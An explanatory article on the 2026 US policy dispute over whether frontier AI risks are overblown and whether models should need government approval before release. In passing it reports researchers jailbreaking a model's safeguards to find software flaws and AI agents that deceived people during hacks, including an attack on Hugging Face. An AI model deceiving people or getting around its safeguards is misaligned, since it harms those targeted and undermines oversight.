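# Arguments that the risks of frontier AI are overblown and the case against a pre-release licensing regime

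## What approval before release means and how the dispute began

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The leading American developers in 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and no federal statute requires them to get permission before releasing a new model. During 2026, the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models it had just released and asked OpenAI to hold back another, but the White House said it was not running an approval system. Current and former technology advisers to President Donald Trump, chiefly David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, argue that critics exaggerate the dangers of frontier models and that a federal approval requirement would slow American companies down. Others want government to have the power to stop an unsafe release.

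Under a pre-release licensing regime, a developer may not legally release a model until a public authority has approved it. In the United States, a company likewise may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Software has mostly followed the opposite principle, permissionless innovation, under which anyone may launch a new product without prior approval and the law deals with harms as they appear.

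### The parts of a licence

A licensing law can barely affect the industry or stop it, depending on the law's details. Five design choices account for most of the difference.

The law must define which models it covers. It can use a FLOP threshold, based on the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer can calculate that number in advance, but it measures the size of the training run, and a smaller model may later reach the same abilities. A threshold based on what a model can do is more closely tied to the danger, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the law applies to it. The law must also deal with open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Nobody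 can recall such a model once copies have spread, so a check after release comes too late.

Examiners can test a model for uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using it compared with other tools such as web search. They can also test its safeguards by looking for a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what those safeguards are meant to prevent. The pass mark matters as much as the test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours, and describes complete resistance to jailbreaks as probably impossible. If so, a rule that failed a model for any jailbreak would fail every model.

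Requiring approval before release means someone in government must decide whether a model may be released. The natural civilian candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Congress could instead choose an intelligence agency, a new commission or a cabinet secretary. These options would differ in expertise and exposure to political pressure.

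The law also needs a rule for what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. The developer may be free to release, or may have to keep waiting. The FDA uses both rules. A company may begin a clinical trial 30 days after filing its plans unless the agency objects, but it may not sell the finished drug until the agency approves it. Under the second rule, an understaffed office can block a product by failing to reach a decision.

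Finally, a licensing regime needs penalties and appeals. A licence has force only if a company that releases a model without approval faces fines or must withdraw it. A company that is refused approval needs written reasons and an independent body to hear its objection.

### From disclosure to veto

Of the main ways to oversee AI developers, licensing involves government the most and public disclosure the least. California's SB 53, a disclosure law signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but gives no official the power to reject one. Audits go further than disclosure because an independent auditor, a private body that government may certify, checks whether a developer's practices match its promises. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require such audits, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from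 the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk.

Under voluntary testing, developers may choose to give the government early access to a model. The Commerce Department's standards institute has had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public reporting of the tests. Under mandatory testing, a developer must submit the model or the test results but may still release the model whatever the results show. The authority's judgment binds the developer only if the authority has a veto. A pre-release licence is a veto that applies by default, so the developer cannot release a model until the authority approves it.

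Unlike all of these, product liability leaves the release decision to the company, which must by law pay for any harm that a defect in its product later causes.

The scale describes the law, and practice can differ from it. Under de facto licensing, no law requires approval, but developers cannot safely release a model without it. Much of the American argument since June 2026 is about whether the United States already has de facto licensing.

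### The advisers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the president and runs no agency. While in office he accused a "doomer industrial complex" of pursuing regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by a regulated company so that they serve it and burden its rivals. ("Doomer" is a dismissive word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.)

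Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI until the end of June 2026 and played a central part in the administration's AI Action Plan. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that he also helped broker agreements in May 2026 under which Google, Microsoft and xAI give the government early access to their models. Opposing a licence has therefore not meant rejecting all testing.

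Michael Kratsios still heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He has complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", yet in June his office was one of the two that asked OpenAI to limit a release. Dean Ball worked in the same office in 2025 and helped draft the Action Plan before leaving that August. He shares much of the administration's distrust of regulation but disagrees with Sacks about how serious the risks are.

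### From the Paris speech to the June order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. That June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, set out to remove regulatory barriers but kept a role for government testing by assigning CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

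The tone changed with Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic judged it too good at finding exploitable software flaws for general release and offered a preview to roughly 50 companies. When Anthropic proposed raising that number to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The column discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. By early May officials were discussing a formal government review of new models, and some publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI".

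Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, with AI executives invited to the Oval Office. He cancelled the ceremony after an overnight campaign by Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, saying he did not want a regulatory "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. Accounts differ on what he had turned down. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory 90-day review. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes the draft, under which developers "would be able to" give access for up to 90 days, and reports that the draft already said it did not create a licence requirement. The quoted wording is the better evidence, and it suggests that the dispute in late May was over the length of a voluntary access period.

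On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 without a ceremony. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3(a) gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models count as a "covered frontier model". Section 3(b) gave them the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can find out whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" for early use. The government's access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the model's release to the trusted partners, which may itself be weeks ahead of a public launch. Press reports usually place the 30 days before public release instead.

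Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is weaker than a prohibition because it doesn't limit the powers agencies hold under other laws, which section 5(a) expressly preserves.

### The interventions of June and July

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the company received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

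Export law restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad, and it treats disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the controls on these models the first known American use of such powers against a particular frontier model. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for the export or deemed export of the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government had required a licence to export the models, and only after their launch, so the practical result was closer to a product recall than to approval before release.

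The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which had a product to defend, answered the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws. The Center for AI Safety countered that Anthropic itself had thought the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so a government could reasonably worry about a way around them. Mythos 5 returned to some American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and general access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

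While the Anthropic models were still offline, Kratsios's office and the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. No statute or directive backed the request. OpenAI complied on 26 June with a preview for around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

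After further tests by CAISI, OpenAI launched the model to the public on 9 July. A source had told reporters that the administration had given a green light, but a White House official rejected the phrase. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the official as saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". This is correct as a description of the law but leaves out much about OpenAI's position. The company had just watched its main rival lose two products overnight and had reason to avoid a confrontation. Fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation, however, because a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the directive to Anthropic.

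### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed selected companies the next day and told them the text would stay private. What outsiders know of the framework comes from the order and leaks, and can be compared with the parts of a licence described above.

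The framework's leaked definition, published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. It excludes open models, although Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering an extension to open-weight ones. The order prescribes tests of cyber capabilities and does not mention biological weapons. The NSA's director decides which models are covered and also has a leading role in setting the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this combination because no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

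On paper, the order sets up voluntary testing and gives the government no veto over releases. Once the access period ends, nothing in the text prevents a developer from releasing its model, even if the government has not responded. Developers face no penalty under the order for declining to take part. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misclassified its model cannot appeal under it.

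Several observers think the paper is misleading. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in June of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" around the order. Their suspicion is hard to check while the text stays secret. The legal group Protect Democracy sued to obtain it on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and to which customers, without oversight from Congress.

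The government replied on 30 October that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal. The index lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages to AI companies, most of them emails, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, which indicates that officials were already clearing customers during the GPT-5.6 episode. The index does not show what would have happened to a company that ignored the officials. The most recent reports, from the first week of November 2026, describe the framework as still secret and mention no court ruling on the refusal.

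### Three positions

Sacks, Krishnan and their allies argue that the dangers of frontier models are exaggerated and that the United States would lose more in innovation than it gained in safety by requiring approval before release. Supporters of a veto think some models could do enough harm to justify letting government block their release. Anthropic is among them and asks for a statutory process with clear technical criteria. Others accept that the dangers are real but prefer to address them through disclosure, independent audits and product liability, because they expect licensing to be slow, open to political abuse or easy for large companies to exploit.

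## The argument that the dangers are exaggerated

Someone who calls the dangers of frontier AI exaggerated may mean that current models cannot do great harm, or that future models will not do so either. Tests and incident records can settle much of the dispute over current models. Claims about future models are forecasts, and they matter more for licensing because a licensing law would mostly apply to models that nobody has built yet. A person can consistently believe that current models are fairly safe and that government should be ready to block a future one.

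The sceptics do not all make the same claim, as their statements of September 2026 show. In the second week of that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before without attracting as much attention. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing a slowdown, which OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk endorsed.

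Trump answered two days later. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes posts in which he called the idea of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His claim covers all future models indefinitely, and the main reassurance he offered was his own presence in office. He also said his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which is inconsistent with calling the danger a hoax.

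The same day, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and agreed with him, but his own claim was weaker. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying that predictions of AI ending the world were "not grounded in science", though a prediction can lack scientific support and still come true. Huang also advised AI developers to slow down or stop if they thought they were losing control, and he praised Coxon's courage. He thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). By 23 September he had less patience and was calling forecasts of doom "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

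Sacks's language resembles Trump's, but he makes a weaker claim. "I think this is becoming a panic", he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He told Bloomberg on 14 September that the leading companies should make their own products safe and slow down voluntarily if necessary. A Chinese summary of that interview, 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), reports that he favoured holding them liable for unsafe models and called transparency and audit standards a good idea if the auditors were truly independent. Since audits would be pointless for a product that could not do harm, his position is better read as denying both that the danger has arrived and that government should manage it.

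Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast had come close to this in 2025. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a hostile commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that they agreed several times that AI poses an existential risk, meaning it could end humanity or ruin its future. They held that the risks were real but had not arrived. The transcript mostly does not identify the speakers, so the concession can be attributed to the group but not with certainty to Sacks.

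### The record of warnings

The most familiar argument for discounting the danger is that AI companies have raised the alarm before and nothing happened. The usual example is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the largest version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released progressively larger versions and published the full model that November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, and the caution now looks excessive.

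Sacks made a similar complaint about Mythos, saying Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem. After Anthropic's public release in June, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims made for language models, spelled out the argument in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He recalled that Anthropic had called the model too dangerous to release, held hushed meetings in Washington and seen its valuation jump. Two months later, he wrote, it "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the model to anyone who would pay, and the world had not ended.

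Both examples are weaker than they look. OpenAI presented its GPT-2 decision as a precaution against possible abuse, not a prediction of catastrophe. People have since used stronger text generators for spam and impersonation, so OpenAI identified a real kind of misuse, even though it was wrong about that model. The public received Mythos only as Fable 5, the version with safeguards, so Marcus's account shows an inconsistency only if the safeguards make no difference. Amazon's researchers got around some of them. That is a reason to doubt the safeguards, but hardly evidence that the underlying model is harmless.

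Even if every past warning had been false, that would justify trusting the speaker less but would not show that the next model is safe. Suppose a person thinks a new model has a 5% chance of being seriously dangerous before hearing from its developer. If the developer warns about every model, safe or not, its warning carries no information, and the estimate should stay at 5% rather than fall. If the developer warns about 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, the warning triples the odds and the estimate rises to about 14%, even though most of the warnings will be false alarms.

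The harmless releases are some evidence that the risk is low, but how strong depends on how many there have been. Ten releases without a disaster are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as 26% per release. A hundred would lower that ceiling to about 3%. These figures hold only if every release is equally risky, which is a poor assumption when each model can do things that the last one could not.

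The sceptics have a stronger argument when they complain that many warnings have no date. Nobody can prove such a warning wrong, so its author can repeat it indefinitely, but critics also cannot say that it has already failed. The *All-In* hosts made that mistake when they said that the fears voiced at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023, "have been discredited", even though they granted that the risks were real and had yet to arrive. Amodei's September essay is easier to test. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" unless the necessary guardrails were in place, with damage possibly reaching hundreds of billions of dollars. That window runs from March to September 2027. If no swarm comes close to that ability by then, critics will have a fair case against his judgement, although he could still credit the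 guardrails.

Distrust of Anthropic matters less when others can examine the model themselves. Platformer reported in May that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. The model also alarmed officials who had no wish to flatter Anthropic, because the administration was fighting the company in court at the time over a Pentagon contract.

### Why no company has run away with the lead

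Some of the most alarming forecasts describe a loop in which a model that is good at AI research helps build a better model, which helps build a better one still. The company that starts the loop first leaves its rivals behind. People in the field call this a rapid take-off. It would end with one company, or one machine, holding an ability nobody else could check.

In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", mainly because no runaway leader had emerged (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). He said that five American companies were competing at the frontier, with the best models "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and each release leapfrogging the last. Open models, he added, offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost. He also argued that people still had to supply context, prompt the models heavily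 and verify the results, and that the models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. Sacks called the situation "Goldilocks" and described artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, as overhyped.

The reasoning is sound against the scenario it addresses. If one company's models were improving themselves much faster than everyone else's, its lead should have grown, but no such growth was visible in the summer of 2025. Events in 2026 further supported Sacks. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already putting that estimate in doubt.

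The clustering of benchmark scores is evidence against a single winner, but the whole industry could still be speeding up, since companies that accelerate together can stay close together. Outsiders can also compare only the models that companies choose to reveal, and Mythos showed that a developer may keep a strong model from the public.

Close competition also protects against only some dangers. Sacks feared an "Orwellian" future in which one model or faction rules everyone, and rivals of equal strength do make that less likely. But they do nothing to stop a criminal from using a model to break into a hospital's computers. Five companies with the same capability give the criminal more places to find such a model than one company would, and cheap open models add to the supply. The field has not stayed as wide as Sacks described. By September 2026, 凤凰网 reports, he was calling the industry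 a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Sacks's remarks on human control should also be reconsidered. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News describes a series of hacks in which AI agents deceived people, including a July 2026 attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei gave that attack as one reason to slow down, and "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" as another. The second is the loop that Sacks said in August 2025 was not happening. Even if he was right then, it may be happening now.

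### Giving defenders the same tools

Sacks welcomed the broad release of GPT-5.5 because defenders could use it. The world's software already contains many undiscovered flaws, and the argument is that attackers will eventually have AI that can find them. If maintainers get equally good tools right away, they can fix the flaws before anyone exploits them, whereas withholding a model from the public leaves most defenders without help.

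People who make this argument accept that the model is very good at finding flaws but dispute who should have it. Their position is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that Anthropic was raising a false alarm. If the alarm about Mythos had been false, a similar model would be of little use to defenders.

OpenAI also gave different users different versions of GPT-5.5. The public version had strict guardrails. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes a separate limited preview, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, which a source called roughly equal to Mythos. Defenders approved for the highest tier of access could hunt for bugs, study malware and reverse-engineer attacks, but OpenAI still blocked tasks such as stealing credentials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the company's approach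 as access and safeguards in proportion to the user and the task. The release that Sacks praised thus combined wide access to a guarded model with restricted access to a freer one, which makes it a good precedent for sorting users but a poor one for the view that restriction is unnecessary.

The short gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5 supports both sides of the argument. If a rival can match a withheld model within weeks, withholding it delays attackers only briefly, and defenders go without it in the meantime. But a short gap also gives banks, hospitals and government offices less time to repair their systems before attackers catch up. Which point matters more depends on how fast defenders can install fixes once they know of a flaw. Repairing a flaw that took a capable model to find can still require a maintainer, a test and thousands of separate updates.

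The argument is also hard to extend from software to biology. A programmer can close a security hole for every user with one update, but a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute. A person may therefore accept the case for wide access to hacking tools and reject it for help with pathogens.

### Who gains from alarm

Sacks has also long argued that the warnings serve the people who give them. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a strategy "based on fear-mongering" and held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A month later, Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, described him as alleging a $1 billion plot to turn the public against AI.

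In September 2026 the charge became more political. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his co-hosts suggested the new alarm was a "psyop", a coordinated campaign of psychological manipulation, tied to the coming election and the growing threat from open-source AI. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) adds that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated". Huang made a commercial version of the argument about cybersecurity, asking at an investment conference, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?"

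A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. Marcus observes that Anthropic's valuation rose after the Mythos announcement, but investors would pay more for the company whether it had built a powerful model or misled them into thinking it had. Even proof that someone had coordinated the September warnings would explain how they spread without showing whether they were right.

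The companies' behaviour only partly fits the theory that they warn of AI's dangers out of commercial interest. The *All-In* hosts said that Anthropic's warnings coincided with key moments in its fundraising, but *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode* replies that the company had just closed a funding round when it gave the warning in question, and that both it and OpenAI had been playing down existential risk for some time. Commercial interest can evidently push a chief executive toward reassurance as well as alarm. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Altman telling a Fox News interviewer that a machine takeover "doesn't seem to me to be where things are heading".

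Trump unintentionally raised a problem for the theory by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. If the rules would really ruin these companies, their leaders are speaking against their own interest, which normally makes people more believable. Sacks avoids the problem by saying that the companies want something in return. In his essay, Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could discuss a coordinated slowdown, and Sacks answered that safety is a basic duty and should not be a bargaining chip. His explanation is coherent, but he would still have to show that the proposed rules would help the companies that ask for them, which is a separate question from how dangerous the models are.

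The sceptics have interests too. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on the day Huang took Trump's call, as investors worried that a slowdown would reduce spending on AI. Sacks is a technology investor, though his firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House. Trump has tied his presidency to a boom in data centres and stock prices. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the idea that safety talk is a commercial tactic "a convenient line" for those who want AI to advance faster. Anyone who dismisses Amodei because he owns shares in Anthropic would also have to dismiss Huang because he owns shares in Nvidia, and would learn nothing about the models by doing so.

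Sacks and Huang also treat the alarm as harmful in itself. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury". Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, reports that Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. The survey measures public attitudes, and although pessimism might slow the building of data centres, it could still be justified.

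### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful argument for calm that does not depend on anyone's motives. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world and were "normal" in their sense of the word, and they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They say openly that their thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Most participants in the dispute are less explicit about this, and the distinction lets a reader accept the description while doubting the prediction.

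The central idea of this argument is that capability is different from use. In slides based on the paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People then try the products and only later adapt their habits and organisations to them. Each step has its own pace. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which took decades. Narayanan adds that a model's test results do not show whether a product made from it is useful, partly because a model that can do a task may not do it reliably.

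Hospitals, courts and power companies adopt new tools slowly because mistakes have serious consequences and existing rules constrain them. If they adopt AI just as slowly, there should be time to notice problems and respond. In a May 2025 follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

Slow adoption offers less protection against harms that don't depend on institutions adapting. A hacker doesn't have to go through a procurement department and can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten. AI companies are also the quickest users of their own technology and can use a new model in their research immediately. The July attack on Hugging Face came from models that had not gone through decades of diffusion. Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt forecasts of overnight mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason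 to dismiss the risks of misuse or a research loop inside a laboratory.

*AI as Normal Technology* also makes policy recommendations that bear on licensing. It recommends making the reduction of uncertainty a leading policy goal and adopting "resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor think it protects better than restricting access to models, in part because a model often cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones. The same persuasive email may be honest marketing or the start of a fraud, and mail filters, banks and trained employees are better placed than the model to stop the fraud.

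That is convincing for small, frequent harms, since defenders learn from each one. It is less convincing for a single very large harm, where defenders may not get a second chance. Restriction and resilience also need not compete. Anthropic's limited preview of Mythos was meant to give selected companies time to repair their software. A delay adds to resilience when it is used this way, but only postpones the problem if nobody makes repairs.

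Critics have attacked the prediction more than the description. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true, and its writer admits to wanting the same. This argument has the same flaw as the talk of psyops, because a comforting belief may be correct. The reply's more serious purpose is to test the essay against another year of evidence, and its writer acknowledges a large overlap with an earlier rebuttal by the blogger Scott Alexander.

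The essay gives little support to people who oppose AI regulation in general. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell points out that the essay's argument does not apply to laws against existing harms, such as deepfakes, misinformation and the displacement of workers. The reviewer also expects the word "normal" to mislead some readers. Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to understanding the essay in September 2025, five months after the essay.

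## The argument against requiring approval

Someone can think a model dangerous and still oppose a licence for it. In June 2026 Sacks described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon" but warned against "knee-jerk" intervention, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He said he was open to evidence, and that government should do something if there was a problem. His case against approval before release depends on how an approving office would behave and on whether other parts of the law could do its job.

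### Queues and cautious officials

In August 2026, Sacks responded to a post in which Amodei had defended Anthropic's approach to regulation. He called the agency he feared "a DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses drivers and registers cars in many American states and which Americans associate with waiting. He predicted that such an agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and put the United States at a disadvantage against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

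Krishnan instead compared pre-release approval to the regulation of medicines. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he told the Financial Times in an interview published on 3 July, shortly after he left the White House. According to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), he thought developers would have to hire lawyers before releasing anything, and he compared the effect to "sand in the gears". He added that this would never happen under Trump. His promise concerned a formal agency, but only weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models without one.

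The DMV and FDA comparisons describe different delays. The DMV is slow because it has many applicants with short errands, whereas the FDA has far fewer applicants but requires years of evidence from each. A licence limited to a handful of frontier developers would attract few applications, so long reviews seem a greater threat than long queues. But applications would multiply if the law treated every revision of a model as a new model. Developers keep adjusting models after launch, sometimes to repair a safeguard, and those repairs would also have to wait for approval.

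Queues can also form in an office with enough staff for its average workload. Suppose one team reviews models, each review takes two weeks on average, and both the submissions and the length of reviews vary at random. In the standard mathematical model of a queue, if the team is busy half the time, a new model waits an average of two weeks before its review starts. If the team is busy 90% of the time, the average wait rises to 18 weeks. Sacks's prediction could therefore come true even if the officials were diligent and competent. But an agency can avoid most of this waiting by keeping spare capacity, so the delays would depend heavily on how much Congress was willing to spend.

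More funding would not change the incentives of the official who approves a model. Suppose a model would bring the public $10 billion of benefits in its first year and has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so releasing the model is the better choice on average. But the safest course for the official's career is to ask for more tests. If she approves the model and the harm occurs, Congress will hold hearings about her decision. Another six months of tests would deprive the public of about $5 billion of benefits, but hardly anyone could name the discovery or business they would otherwise have had.

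Economists who criticise the FDA have made this argument since the 1970s. People injured by a bad drug know who approved it, whereas people who die waiting for a good one usually don't know that it could have saved them. An official can be cautious for this reason while sincerely believing that one more test is prudent.

The argument is weaker for the largest AI companies than for drugs. A developer whose model is stuck in review knows what it is losing and can complain to Congress, the press and the president. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, its customers noticed at once. An official might well fear an angry president more than an unlikely accident, and so approve the model too quickly. The bias towards caution is likely to be strongest against applicants that nobody powerful will defend, such as a startup or a university group that wants to publish an open-weight model.

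Congress could also change the official's incentives by deciding what happens when the agency misses a deadline. If a developer may release its model unless the agency objects within 30 days, the official cannot protect herself by doing nothing and has to give written reasons for stopping the release. The official's incentives therefore suggest that review will lean towards caution, but the delay caused by a particular law would have to be measured.

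### Permission and power

The advisers' alternative is permissionless innovation, which American officials applied to the internet in the 1990s. The Clinton administration's 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. Nobody needed a federal licence to open an online shop, a search engine or a social network, and most of the companies that came to dominate those businesses worldwide were American.

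The argument against requiring approval is that neither officials nor founders can tell in advance which uses of a new technology people will value, so it is better to let many people try things and to correct the mistakes. Makers learn something from a product that fails, but when an official wrongly refuses one, nobody finds out what it would have done. This approach works well as long as the mistakes are small enough to correct, and supporters of licensing doubt that mistakes with frontier models will stay that small.

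The 1990s are also an imperfect precedent for what Sacks now proposes. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Internet companies therefore needed no permission and also escaped much of the liability that Sacks wants AI companies to bear. Josh Marshall, who edits the left-leaning site Talking Points Memo, is openly contemptuous of Sacks but agrees with him that liability is a key issue. In Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, he blames much of Big Tech's record on externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than a company and its customers. The history of the internet shows that software can flourish without licences, but not that it would have flourished as quickly if its makers had paid for the harm it caused.

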